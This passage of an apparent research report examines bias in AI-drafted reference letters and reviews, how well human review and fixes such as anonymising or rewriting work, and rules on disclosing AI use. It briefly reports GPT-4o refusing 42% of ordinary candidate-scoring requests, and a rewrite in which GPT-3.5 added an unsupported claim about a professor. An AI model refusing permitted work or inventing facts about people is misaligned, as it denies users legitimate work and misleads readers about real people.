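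That conclusion is uncertain because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. The AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters used the list, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. The two sets of jobs therefore already differed by about 0.03, while the advantage that Kaya and Bogers credit to the combination is only 0.041 (0.854 − 0.813). The paper reports this advantage as 0.063, but that is the gap between the recruiters' later searches and the work of those who skipped the list.

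The evidence that recruiters improved the list itself is better, because that comparison uses the same jobs. The ratio rose from 0.710 for the AI's top recommendations to 0.791 for the people recruiters picked from the list. The recruiters could not have done this by counting women, because the system hid names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny raised the ratio. Among recruiters who used the list, the ratio was 0.734 for candidates they saw, 0.783 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted.

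A higher ratio also does not prove that recruiters treated equally qualified people more equally. Kaya and Bogers call their measure "conditional" parity, but for these results the only condition was that a CV was available online. The ratio compares all the women in the database with all the men, whatever their occupations. An unbiased recruiter looking for electricians would probably get a ratio well below 1, because most of the electricians in the database are men.

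### Why a single letter cannot show skew

The Jobindex recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per job on average, while someone reviewing a reference letter sees one. The GPT-5 letters for Alex used slightly more prosocial words, such as "dependable", with "she" than with "he". In a letter of 310 words, the difference is

310 × (0.0327 − 0.0279) ≈ 1.5 words

This gap was probably due to chance, but a real gap of the same size would look the same to a reviewer. The letter would describe Alex acceptably whether the professor kept or deleted "dependable." The pattern appears only across many letters, none of which is wrong on its own.

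Larger gaps are nearly as hard to see. In the letters that GPT-3.5 wrote from renamed biographies, the gender gap in the share of agentic sentences was about 0.27 standard deviations. If the shares follow a bell curve, a reviewer who knew about this gap and guessed from the share alone whether a letter described a man or a woman would be right about 55% of the time.

To detect the gap reliably, a reviewer would need many letters about men and many about women. The usual formula for the number in each group is

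n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the gap in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With d = 0.27, n is about 215, or 430 letters in total. A professor who writes ten letters a year would need 43 years. A large university could collect that many in one season, though the letters would describe people with different records, which makes any gap harder to interpret.

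Some skew is visible in a single draft. A reviewer can question a phrase that raises doubt, such as "she can do the job", or delete a sentence that praises a professor's perspective "as a Hispanic female". When the skew consists of missing facts, a reviewer can also correct it without recognizing it as skew. A social worker who checked Gemma's summary of the woman's case against the notes could have restored the fall it left out, without seeing the man's version.

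Skew in tone and emphasis is harder to fix, partly because reviewers may focus on other things. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which physicians kept the pleasantries from GPT-4's drafts and edited the substance. That is sensible for a message to a patient, but a committee uses the general praise in a reference letter as part of its evidence, and a model can describe men and women differently in that praise without getting any fact wrong.

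### How far this applies to letters and performance reviews

None of these experiments asked the people who sign reference letters or performance reviews to edit skewed drafts, so the results cannot show how much skew a professor or manager would remove. The findings from medicine and recruiting are still useful, but they apply better to some documents than to others.

The findings on errors apply most directly to care records, where a professional checks a draft about a patient or client, and less directly to reference letters. A physician can recognise bad advice about a blood clot from general medical knowledge, even without knowing the patient, but a professor can't use general knowledge to judge whether Anna Reyes's lab reports were among the best in the class. A professor may do better than the physicians did if he taught her closely, or worse if he remembers only her grade. Managers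 are probably in between, because many have records of an employee's work but may not consult them.

The screening experiments show that biased advice can influence people's choices, but their participants received explicit recommendations, whereas a professor writing a recommendation letter receives a draft. The influence could be weaker for the professor, because a draft contains no explicit preference between candidates, or stronger, because replacing the draft's wording takes effort.

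There is a little evidence that edited text keeps some of the draft's character. In the cancer study that Hu and colleagues summarise, physicians' replies were longer and more consistent when they had GPT-4's help than when they wrote alone. GPT-4's own drafts were also longer than the replies physicians wrote alone. The study involved only six physicians and did not measure skew.

A draft can also influence a signatory before any editing begins. Surati, Bellini and Black (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI in late 2025. The recruiters generally believed that they had the final say, but AI tools had often helped to define the job, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said. A recruiter could therefore make every decision personally and still rely on criteria and summaries that AI had helped to produce. The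 interviews cannot show how common this is, because only 19 of the 560 people approached on LinkedIn took part.

Performance reviews can have the same problem when software such as Citigroup's selects the evidence. A manager might correct every sentence and never notice that the draft left out an important project.

### When review works

Reviewers correct drafts best when they know the subject. The British social worker who removed a false statement about suicidal thoughts knew that the client had not mentioned any. Someone who received only the finished note would have had no reason to doubt it. The physicians who signed their own dictated notes also knew what they had meant to say, but they still missed about half of the remaining significant errors.

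Reviewers need source notes as well as memory. The best evidence for this is the success of the transcriptionists, who normally compare the text with the recording. For a letter, the equivalent might be Reyes's marks and the professor's notes on her lab work. Source notes matter most for finding omissions.

Checking a draft against notes takes time. According to *For the record*, clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. In another study that Hu and colleagues summarise, access to GPT-4's drafts increased the time physicians spent reading messages and did not reduce the time they spent replying. According to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real patient messages found that AI-drafted replies often create more editing work than they save. The drafts were often too long and included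 irrelevant or inaccurate medical details that physicians had to catch. Boston Consulting Group estimates that AI saves up to 40% of the time managers spend writing reviews, but if employers give managers 40% less time for the whole task, they may remove the time needed for checking.

Reviewers must also be free to reject the draft, and in everyday practice clinicians often do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of AI drafts. They may never have read some of the rest, because the system drafted replies even to messages that nobody answered. In another study, summarised by Hu and colleagues, clinicians used 17.5% of GPT-4's drafts, and used only 2.6% with little or no editing. The physicians in Biro's simulation had to review and edit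 every draft, so the results may understate how well physicians protect patients when they can ignore a poor draft and write their own reply. But low use does not show that the drafts clinicians did send were free of errors.

The Jobindex recruiters had a similar choice and skipped the AI's list for 37% of jobs. But many of the American recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed felt pushed to use AI by orders from superiors, the need to work faster and applicants who used it themselves. Professionals in the European experiment wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model and rarely found out whether their decisions had been right.

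Reviewers can also lose the skills they need to work without a draft. Surati and colleagues found signs of this among the recruiters, especially junior ones, even though they reported only marginal gains in efficiency. A manager who has always started from a generated review may struggle to write a better one, even if they are allowed to reject it.

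## Which changes to drafting reduce the problem?

A reviewer has less to correct if the first draft is better. The easiest way to try to improve it is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be fair.

### Telling the model to be fair

Wan and Chang tried this with the three models in their benchmark, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They added a fairness instruction to the end of 96 randomly drawn prompts for each kind of document. They used the same prompts to test selective rewriting, in which a classifier finds the communal sentences in a finished draft and the model rewrites them to be more agentic. The table shows their overall bias score, which averages the scores for gender, race and the two combined. A lower score means the groups received more similar language.

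| Documents and model | No remedy | Fairness instruction | Selective rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds, GPT-3.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 | 24.1 |
| All three kinds, Mistral 7B | 36.0 | 64.8 | 37.6 |
| All three kinds, Llama 3 8B | 45.9 | 43.0 | 41.9 |
| Reference letters, GPT-3.5 | 32.7 | 39.1 | 19.6 |
| Reference letters, Mistral 7B | 33.7 | 86.4 | 22.9 |
| Reference letters, Llama 3 8B | 44.4 | 33.6 | 13.7 |

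The fairness instruction had inconsistent effects, lowering the score in five of the nine combinations of model and document and raising it in four. In GPT-3.5's reference letters, the gender score fell from 41.0 to 3.2, so the gap in the share of agentic sentences shrank from roughly 4.5 percentage points to 1.3. But the race score rose from 13.6 to 51.4, so the spread between racial groups nearly doubled, and a university that checked only for gender would have missed this.

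Some of these changes are probably noise. With 96 prompts, each of the eight groups had only about 12 per kind of document. On the full benchmark, the same models without any remedy averaged 34.4, 45.8 and 56.8, so the choice of prompts alone moved their averages by 10 to 13 points. GPT-3.5's improvement of 11.8 points is within that range, but Mistral's deterioration of 28.8 points is well above it.

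Instructions did little to reduce gender bias in newer models either, at least when the models scored résumés. Hoffstedde and colleagues told five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. The advantage for women's names fell from 0.162 points to 0.137, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.306). The standardised effect fell from 0.38 to 0.29 for GPT-4o but rose from 0.07 to 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tried only one wording, and another might work better.

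Gerszberg and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, by adding a statement about the company's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion, or a request for reasons. Neither reduced bias consistently. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, so a harmless-looking instruction can have unintended effects on decisions.

### Giving the model better notes

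Giving the model more facts about the person leaves it less to invent and less need to fill gaps with what is typical of a man or a woman. The evidence for this is indirect but mostly favourable. Letters that models wrote from full biographies had a smaller gender gap than letters from sparse prompts, and differences between generated résumés shrank when researchers supplied specific education and experience.

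*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) also tested biographies, with a language model writing 400 about men and 400 about women for each type of prompt. With a neutral prompt, 61.0% of sentences about men and 59.1% of those about women were agentic, a gap small enough to be due to chance. With a deliberately biased prompt, the shares were 63.1% for men and 28.8% for women. A signatory whose request relies on stereotypes can therefore introduce far more skew than the model would have added.

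Good notes do not guarantee an even-handed draft. In Rickman's test, Gemma was given a social worker's full description of each person and still summarised men and women differently. The notes themselves can also be uneven, for example if a professor records what male students discovered but how helpful female students were.

### Leaving out the name until the draft is finished

A signatory can call the subject "the applicant" in the prompt, ask for a draft that uses "they", and add the name and pronouns afterwards. If nothing else in the notes indicates gender, the prompt is the same whether the applicant is a man or a woman, so the model has no basis for treating them differently. The name has to be missing from the prompt as well as the output. In *Bias in the Tails*, the name on the résumé had some effect on the wording of summaries from three of the four models, even though the summaries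 almost always omitted it.

Hoffstedde's team tested removing names from prompts for scoring candidates, not for drafting. Software replaced each name with a placeholder, and the preference for women almost disappeared. That result follows from the design, since the replacement made the two versions of each prompt identical. The more useful finding is that GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. A plain phrase such as "the applicant" might avoid these refusals, but the team did not try it.

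Other facts in a letter can still reveal the applicant's gender. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a US anaesthesiology programme. They removed the names, changed every male term to its female equivalent and trained three models to guess the applicant's gender. The best model was right 63% of the time, which they describe as well above chance, but always guessing "man" would have been right more often because 69% of the letters were about men.

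A fairer measure averages the success rates for men and women, so that guessing scores 50%. The best model scored 57% on this measure, so the letters still contained weak clues to applicants' gender. Masking the most revealing words lowered the score by only about a point. Some of those words, such as "military" and "combat", probably described what applicants had done, so deleting them would make the letters less informative.

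### Rewriting only the flagged sentences

Selective rewriting was the most successful remedy in Wan and Chang's test. It had the lowest bias score in five of the nine combinations of model and document type, including reference letters from all three models. The fairness instruction did best in two, and the unedited drafts did best in the other two.

The method makes every group's text more agentic but doesn't aim to make the groups equal, so it can widen a gap between them. In Mistral's reviews of professors, the share of agentic sentences rose from 42% to 69% for Black men but only from 38% to 51% for Black women. The gap between them grew from 4 points to 17. Hispanic women started 5 points behind Hispanic men and ended 5 points ahead.

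Rewriting can also add fabricated statements. In the review of Carmen, the accounting professor, GPT-3.5 had written that she goes out of her way to make sure everyone keeps up. The rewrite credits her with "implementing effective teaching strategies", which nothing in the original supports. It also keeps the phrase "As a Hispanic female professor" and changes her "unique" perspective to a "unique and strategic" one. The model changed four of the nine sentences, and the classifier counted five as agentic, up from four.

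*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, points out that deciding which outputs to rewrite is a value judgment. A committee hiring a nurse may want to know that an applicant comforts frightened patients, and software that treats communal language as a defect would remove the best evidence of it. It is safer for the classifier only to flag sentences and for the signatory to replace them with something from the notes.

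### Checking every claim against the notes

In claim-by-claim checking, the reviewer looks for each of the draft's claims in the notes to find fabricated statements, then looks for each important note in the draft to find omissions. The best support for this method comes from transcriptionists who corrected dictated medical notes. Reference letters are harder to check this way because many of their claims are opinions.

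Software can do a first pass, but it can raise many false alarms, as the automatic checker in *Bias in the Tails* did.

The following example is an illustration, with invented notes and drafts. Anna Reyes's professor writes down four facts before opening the chatbot:

- She earned an A-minus in organic chemistry.
- She ran a weekly lab section of 18 students.
- When an evaporator failed in week six, she redesigned the experiment, and all 18 students finished it.
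- She is applying for a master's degree in chemistry.

Suppose the model drafts this paragraph: "Anna earned an A-minus in organic chemistry and ran a weekly lab section of 18 students. Her lab reports were consistently among the best in the class. When some equipment failed, she helped her students finish the experiment. She is a joy to teach." The professor marks each sentence:

| Claim in the draft | Mark | What the professor does |
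|---|---|---|
| A-minus, lab section of 18 | Supported | Keeps it |
| Lab reports among the best | Unsupported | Looks up the marks or deletes it |
| Helped her students finish | Supported, but weaker than the notes | Restores "redesigned the experiment" |
| A joy to teach | Evaluative | Replaces it with a judgment the professor holds and can explain |

The professor then runs a name-swap test by entering the same notes with the name changed to "Daniel Reyes". Suppose the new draft differs only in the third sentence, which now reads "he took charge and redesigned the experiment". The professor rechecks the notes and finds that "redesigned" is the accurate verb for either student. The difference does not prove that the model is biased, because a second draft about Anna might also have said "took charge".

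The finished paragraph reads: "Anna earned an A-minus in organic chemistry and ran a weekly lab section of 18 students. When an evaporator failed in week six, she redesigned the experiment, and all 18 finished it. In nine years of teaching this course, I have known one other student who could have done that." The professor wrote the last sentence because a model would have no basis for it. Replacing "Anna" with "Daniel" would now change only the name and the pronoun.

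### Replacing the letter with a form

Some medical specialties have replaced most of the free text with ratings. Morgan's *Digital Signature* (2025) describes the eSLOR, an electronic form that the American Orthopaedic Association (AOA) runs for residency applicants, with numerical ratings and questions based on six standard competencies. According to the AOA's *Electronic Standardized Letter of Recommendation (eSLOR)*, the form replaces a separate narrative letter but still has a "generous comments box". A model can fill that box with the same general praise as before.

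*Race and gender based differences in descriptions of applicants* found small differences by gender and race in the wording of traditional orthopaedic letters, but not in standardised ones. This is encouraging, although the study compared existing letters rather than assigning writers to a format. *A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation* reports that committees read standardised letters faster than narrative ones and agreed more about what they meant. Urology began requiring two letters on a new form in 2026, and *The Society of Academic Urology* (2026) still describes greater objectivity as an expected benefit rather than an observed one.

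Forms do not remove bias or inflation. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* (Rana, Malerba and Shanker, 2026) cites a study of neurosurgery forms in which women more often received letters of "minimal assurance" in the narrative sections. *"Inflation" and Bias in Letters of Recommendation* (OrthoBuzz, 2020) reports that writers in orthopaedics marked 48% of applicants as "ranked to guarantee match", the highest recommendation.

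A top mark given to 48% of applicants has the same weakness as praise given to everyone. If 20% of applicants are outstanding and all of them get the top mark, the mark raises the probability that an applicant is outstanding from 20% to about 42% (0.20 ÷ 0.48). If writers gave the mark to only 25% of applicants, that probability could rise to 80%. Morgan warns that forms will also lose their value if AI generates the responses without any real assessment behind them. An institution can reduce that risk by having the signatory choose the ratings before the model drafts any comments.

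### Auditing many documents together

Mao and colleagues recommend structured review, bias-aware training and standard templates, none of which they tested. They also suggest checking letters with word-counting software or a second model. A single letter gives such software little to compare, but a hospital or university can test the drafting tool itself:

1. Collect a varied sample of the notes that staff really use, and remove anything that identifies the subjects.
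2. Make matched versions of each set of notes, with many different names.
3. Generate each version more than once, to see how much drafts vary when nothing changes.
4. Score the drafts on measures chosen in advance, including fabricated statements and omissions as well as tone.
5. Compare the drafts within each pair before averaging.

The third step matters even for models set to be as consistent as possible. When Hoffstedde's team removed the names, 17% of the pairs of identical prompts still received different scores.

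For an average difference within pairs, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = (z + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, z is the cut-off for significance, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For one measure at the 5% threshold, z is 1.96. For 30 measures with a Bonferroni correction, the threshold drops to 0.05 ÷ 30 and z rises to about 3.14:

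| Size of gap (d) | Pairs needed for one measure | Pairs needed for 30 measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.25 | 126 | 254 |
| 0.1 | 784 | 1,584 |

Testing three or four measures that matter requires a smaller sample than testing everything the software can count. Detecting differences in rare errors also takes a large sample. If a tool fabricates something in 5% of letters about men and 10% of letters about women, an auditor would need about 430 letters of each kind to detect the difference.

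The Bonferroni correction is strict, so auditors who want to miss fewer real differences can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method instead, as Hoffstedde's team did for some analyses. Auditors sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k ÷ m, where m is the number of tests. They then accept the first k results. This limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5%. In Mao's first comparison of GPT-5's letters, the three smallest p-values were 0.005, 0.045 and 0.047, while the limits were about 0.002, 0.003 and 0.005, so none would pass.

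A correction for multiple testing works only if it includes every test. Rana and colleagues measured 16 features of 431 neurology letters and set their significance threshold at 0.05 ÷ 16, or about 0.003. The one result that passed (p = 0.002) was that full professors used more gendered words, such as "gentleman", for men. But the researchers had run the comparison separately for three academic ranks, which produced more than 40 p-values and calls for a threshold near 0.001.

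The analysis must also account for repeated use of the same notes, because ten letters about one fictional student are not ten independent cases. After accounting for repeated images in a test of dental X-ray assessments, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found small differences by sex in Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations that simpler tests had missed.

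### Could a model make letters fairer than people do?

Some human-written letters contain more doubt-raising phrases about women than about men. Training thousands of professors to write differently is slow, while a single drafting tool is easier to audit and correct. If the tool gave equally good descriptions to people with equal records, using it could reduce a bias that human writers have not removed on their own.

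Newer evidence makes it plausible that AI drafts could be less biased than human writing. GPT-5 used agentic and communal words almost equally for Hannah and Eric. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in the use of such words in German résumés written by several model families, and the résumés were about equally long for German and Turkish names. But neither result shows an improvement on human writers.

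Human-written letters may also contain little bias for a drafting tool to remove. Rana and colleagues found no broad difference by gender or race in neurology letters from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. Their study covers one programme and cannot rule out small differences, but a drafting tool would do little to make letters fairer in a department with letters like these.

Equal wording is also not enough to make a letter useful. The generated letters in Snedegar's experiment achieved equal treatment only by hiding the difference between stronger and weaker candidates. In *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* (2026), Dellarocas argues that managers should use AI to highlight what makes an employee exceptional, not just to polish their prose. This is a proposal rather than a test result, but it addresses that weakness.

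## What do disclosure rules require, and what does disclosure achieve?

A professor who has checked and corrected a generated letter for Anna Reyes must still decide whether to tell the admissions committee, Reyes or the university that a chatbot drafted it. A rule that requires telling one of them does not necessarily help the other two. The committee could discount the general praise or phone the professor to ask for an example. Reyes could correct a wrong grade or point out a missing experiment, much as British patients often spotted errors that AI scribes made, but she would need to see the letter, and many applicants never do. The university could count how many letters its staff draft this way and run name-swap tests on the tool they use.

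### The European rule on published text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" (European Commission, *Article 50*). Deployers are the organisations and professionals who use an AI system in their work. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

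A text needs a label only if someone publishes it, it informs the public, and its topic is of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a published text as one that a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can access. Private correspondence, including professional correspondence, does not count, nor do texts that stay inside an organisation. Public interest covers subjects such as politics, public health and scientific developments that may merit public debate.

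The Commission's examples of texts inside and outside the rule include no reference letters or biographies, but its tests suggest these answers:

| Generated text that nobody has reviewed | Published? | Of public interest? | Label required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference letter sent to an admissions committee | No | Does not matter | Probably not |
| Performance review in an employer's files | No | Does not matter | Probably not |
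| Chatbot's answer to one user's question about a person | No | Does not matter | Probably not |
| Biography of a new accountant on a firm's website | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Referee's report on a conference's public website | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Biography of a candidate for mayor on a news site | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These answers are uncertain because the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The third row is the most surprising. Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT a question, and its answer falsely said that he had murdered his children. The guidelines treat a chatbot's news summary as unpublished if only the person who asked for it can see it, so the same reasoning would probably exclude that answer. A different part of Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, but a reader who knew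 this still would not have known that the murders never happened.

Even the candidate's biography needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. To meet the European Commission's standard for this exemption, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and check its facts. A spell-check or a quick approval is not enough. The exemption no longer applies if AI substantially changes the text after the editor has signed it off. The publisher must also make public who is responsible and how to contact them.

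For texts the rule covers, then, a missing label could mean that a person wrote the biography or that an editor reviewed an AI-generated one. A label usually means that nobody has properly reviewed the text, though a cautious publisher may also label text it has checked. Readers are unlikely to know this. The accompanying *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the label's purpose as telling people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

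The voluntary code appeared on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate for demonstrating compliance. By 18 November, 219 organisations had signed the section for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). These signatories may use a free icon with the letters "AI" and the word "generated" or "modified".

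Signatories that rely on the exemption must have a policy for human review and name whoever is responsible, but the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* does not require them to document the review of each text. Media companies can use their existing editorial procedures. Someone wrongly accused of fraud in a biography may therefore find an editor to complain to but no record of what the editor checked. Even qualified reviewers can fail, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did.

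Article 50 also requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. For systems already on the market in August, that duty began on 2 December 2026. The marks may eventually make some generated letters easier to identify, but the duty does not require a professor to tell the committee that AI drafted a letter.

### What conferences, funders and universities ask for

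Two of the largest machine-learning conferences chose opposite approaches in 2026. ICLR let authors and referees use language models but required them to disclose that use and held them responsible for the output. It said it would reject papers for extensive undisclosed use of a model.

ICML instead divided its referees between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* let authors insist on the ban for their own papers if they were willing to review under it themselves. The organisers used the hidden-phrase method to catch 506 referees breaking the ban. They deleted the offending reviews, and removed every review by the 51 referees who had used a model for more than half of theirs. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the referee assigned to review in return for each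 paper had broken the ban, as Agarwal and colleagues report.

The ICML penalty fell mainly on the referees who broke the rule, although any co-authors lost their paper too. The papers those referees had reviewed did not lose marks for the violation. By contrast, an admissions committee that discounts a generated letter penalizes the applicant, who did not write it.

Some institutions restrict the use of AI instead of relying on disclosure. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its grant reviewers from using generative AI to write their critiques, to protect confidentiality. English-language Wikipedia, probably the best-known publisher of biographies, also restricts what its editors may write with a language model.

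There seem to be few rules of any kind on using AI for reference letters. Thacker (2026), in *The Letter of Recommendation AI Blind Spot Colleges Ignore*, examined the AI policies of 174 US universities and found that 142 had rules about applicants' personal statements, but none formally covered letters of recommendation. The source is a company that sells essay reviews and AI detection. Universities might also put such rules in their instructions to recommenders instead of their AI policies, so the count is a reason to look further but doesn't prove that no rules exist. According to Thacker, Duke University's admissions office told schools that it did not object to teachers and counsellors using AI for letters.

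The review *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* notes that some writers want residency programmes to adopt policies on AI-generated letters, and that a common recommendation is for letter writers to disclose their use of AI.

### Does disclosure cost trust?

The best-known evidence on the effects of disclosure is *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, and that clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

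Disclosing the use of AI reduced trust even when the disclosure said that AI was used only for proofreading or that a person had reviewed the output. Trust also fell among people who used AI often, and it fell whether disclosure was compulsory or voluntary. The loss of trust was greater only when someone else revealed the use of AI.

A follow-up study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), tested the explanation that people who learn someone used AI first see the work as less typical of how the job is done, then doubt the person's commitment, and finally doubt whether the work reflects that person's own judgment. The last doubt is especially damaging for a reference letter, because readers want the signatory's judgment of the subject.

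Other studies suggest that the loss depends on how much AI did and who is reading. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which disclosure did not change trust in the text's quality, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news articles, found that some disclosures did not reduce trust. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which machine-learning experts rated abstracts higher when they knew which ones a model had written or edited than when they had to guess.

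Leysen and colleagues themselves tested readers that are language models, including some of the newest. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the section in which authors must describe their use of AI. Six AI reviewers, among them Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, then rated the versions, giving 23,652 reviews in all. Compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI:

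- Admitting to help with writing, code or research made no significant difference for any reviewer.
- Describing AI as an agent that ran the experiments and drafted the paper significantly lowered the ratings of three reviewers, including Sonnet and Argon.
- Stating that AI had done everything lowered every reviewer's average rating.

The researchers also simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer decides and only one paper discloses the use of an agent. For reviewers with a significant penalty, disclosure caused 8 to 18 more of every 100 accepted papers to be rejected than a second review alone would have. A professor who discloses that a model polished a letter might therefore face no penalty if another model reads it. This is only a guess, because a paper contains its own evidence, while a letter relies much more on trust in its author.

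### Letters and performance reviews

Nobody appears to have tested how admissions committees react when a signatory admits that a model drafted a reference letter. The physicians in *Brain versus bot* weren't told which letters ChatGPT had helped write and had to guess. The nearest experiment is a 2024 study by foundry10 on applicants' own essays. Readers rated the same paragraph of an admissions essay as 22% less authentic and 16% less competent when told that ChatGPT had been involved, according to GradPilot's *How Admissions Readers Evaluate AI-Assisted Essays*. Readers may judge a teacher less harshly than an applicant, because nobody is assessing the teacher's writing.

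Results for job applications are more encouraging. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* describes experiments by four doctoral students at Tilburg University on cover letters written with and without ChatGPT 3.5. In the second experiment, some of the 401 recruiters knew exactly which letters had involved a model. On average, they did not mark those letters down, but they rated the best letters more highly when the applicant had written them unaided, and were more likely to invite those applicants to the next stage. Disclosure therefore restored some of a good letter's value as evidence of the applicant's ability.

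The evidence on employees is about feedback rather than written reviews. In a field experiment from before ChatGPT, *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* found that an AI system's feedback improved employees' productivity, but telling them the feedback came from AI reduced their productivity. The system tracked behaviour at work and recommended improvements, which is different from helping a manager with wording. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked people to imagine receiving identical performance feedback from a person, an AI or both. Reactions depended on the stated source, and people's anxiety about AI played only a limited part.

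Employees may also come to think less of the manager over time. They saw managers who relied heavily on AI for routine emails as less sincere, caring and competent (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*). A performance review is far more personal than a routine email, so the reaction to an AI-drafted review could well be stronger.

### Why signatories keep quiet

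If disclosure costs trust and exposure costs more, a signatory who cares only about trust will disclose when

c < p × e

where c is the loss from disclosing, e is the loss from being exposed and p is the chance of exposure. If exposure is twice as costly as disclosure, silence pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. For a reference letter it is probably far below that, since readers recognise generated text only slightly better than by guessing and few committees seem to screen letters with software.

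Not disclosing can also help the student. In the experiment by Snedegar and colleagues, medical faculty preferred the generated letters when they did not know that any were generated. If a professor discloses, the student loses some of that advantage. Thacker advises applicants not to ask their recommenders to disclose, because the universities have not asked and volunteering the information "creates more risk than it resolves".

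In the formula, a signatory weighs their own losses, but with a reference letter, most of the loss falls on the subject. The professor keeps their job whatever the committee thinks, while Reyes may lose her place to a student whose professor used the same chatbot and said nothing. Schilke and Reimann warn that disclosure can encourage concealment and penalise people who comply with the rules, even when the quality of their work is the same. Here the penalty would fall on Reyes, who had no say in the matter.

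Writers are also less likely than readers to consider disclosure necessary. In a survey of 727 people, their odds of doing so were nearly 80% lower, according to the University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked*. For example, if 70% of readers considered disclosure necessary (odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33), odds 80% lower would be 0.47, or about 32% of writers. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that some participants based their answer on how much the AI had contributed. By that standard, each writer can decide that the contribution was too small to mention.

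Actual behaviour fits this pattern. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that, in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The strongest reason for a compulsory rule is that readers cannot tell how a letter was written, so they may give generic praise too much weight. A rule for everyone also removes some of the disadvantage to those who disclose honestly. If every letter in a pile includes the same disclosure, readers can trust them all less without changing which applicant they rank first.

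The lost trust is not necessarily a harm, either. Schilke and Reimann measured how much people trusted AI users, not whether those users deserved it. The generated letters in Snedegar's experiment did not help faculty tell strong candidates from weak ones, so a committee that trusted such letters less would be judging them more accurately.

However, a compulsory rule is hard to enforce, because an admissions office has few ways to catch a professor who doesn't disclose AI use. If some signatories ignore the rule, the honest ones and their students will still be at a disadvantage. The rule would also have to define "use", which could mean anything from correcting commas to generating a whole letter from a one-line prompt.

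Disclosing only that AI was used may also soon tell readers very little. Leysen and colleagues read the compulsory statements in 160 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, and none reported using no AI, so the fact of AI use would not have distinguished any paper in that sample from another. Only the details did, since 61 papers reported nothing beyond help with writing and similar tasks, while 24 described AI doing research largely on its own.

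On this evidence, requiring staff to tell their university which AI tools they use is easier to defend than requiring a label on every AI-drafted letter. The university could then audit the tools without making any student's application look worse. But the committee reading a letter would still not know how far to rely on it.

### Stating what the signatory checked

The professor could give the committee a statement more useful than a label: "A language model drafted this letter from my notes. I checked the grade, the size of the lab section and the redesigned experiment against my records. The comparison with earlier students is my own." The committee would then know which claims come from records and which is the professor's judgment. It could also ask to see the records, so making a false statement would be riskier for the professor than leaving a disclosure box unticked.

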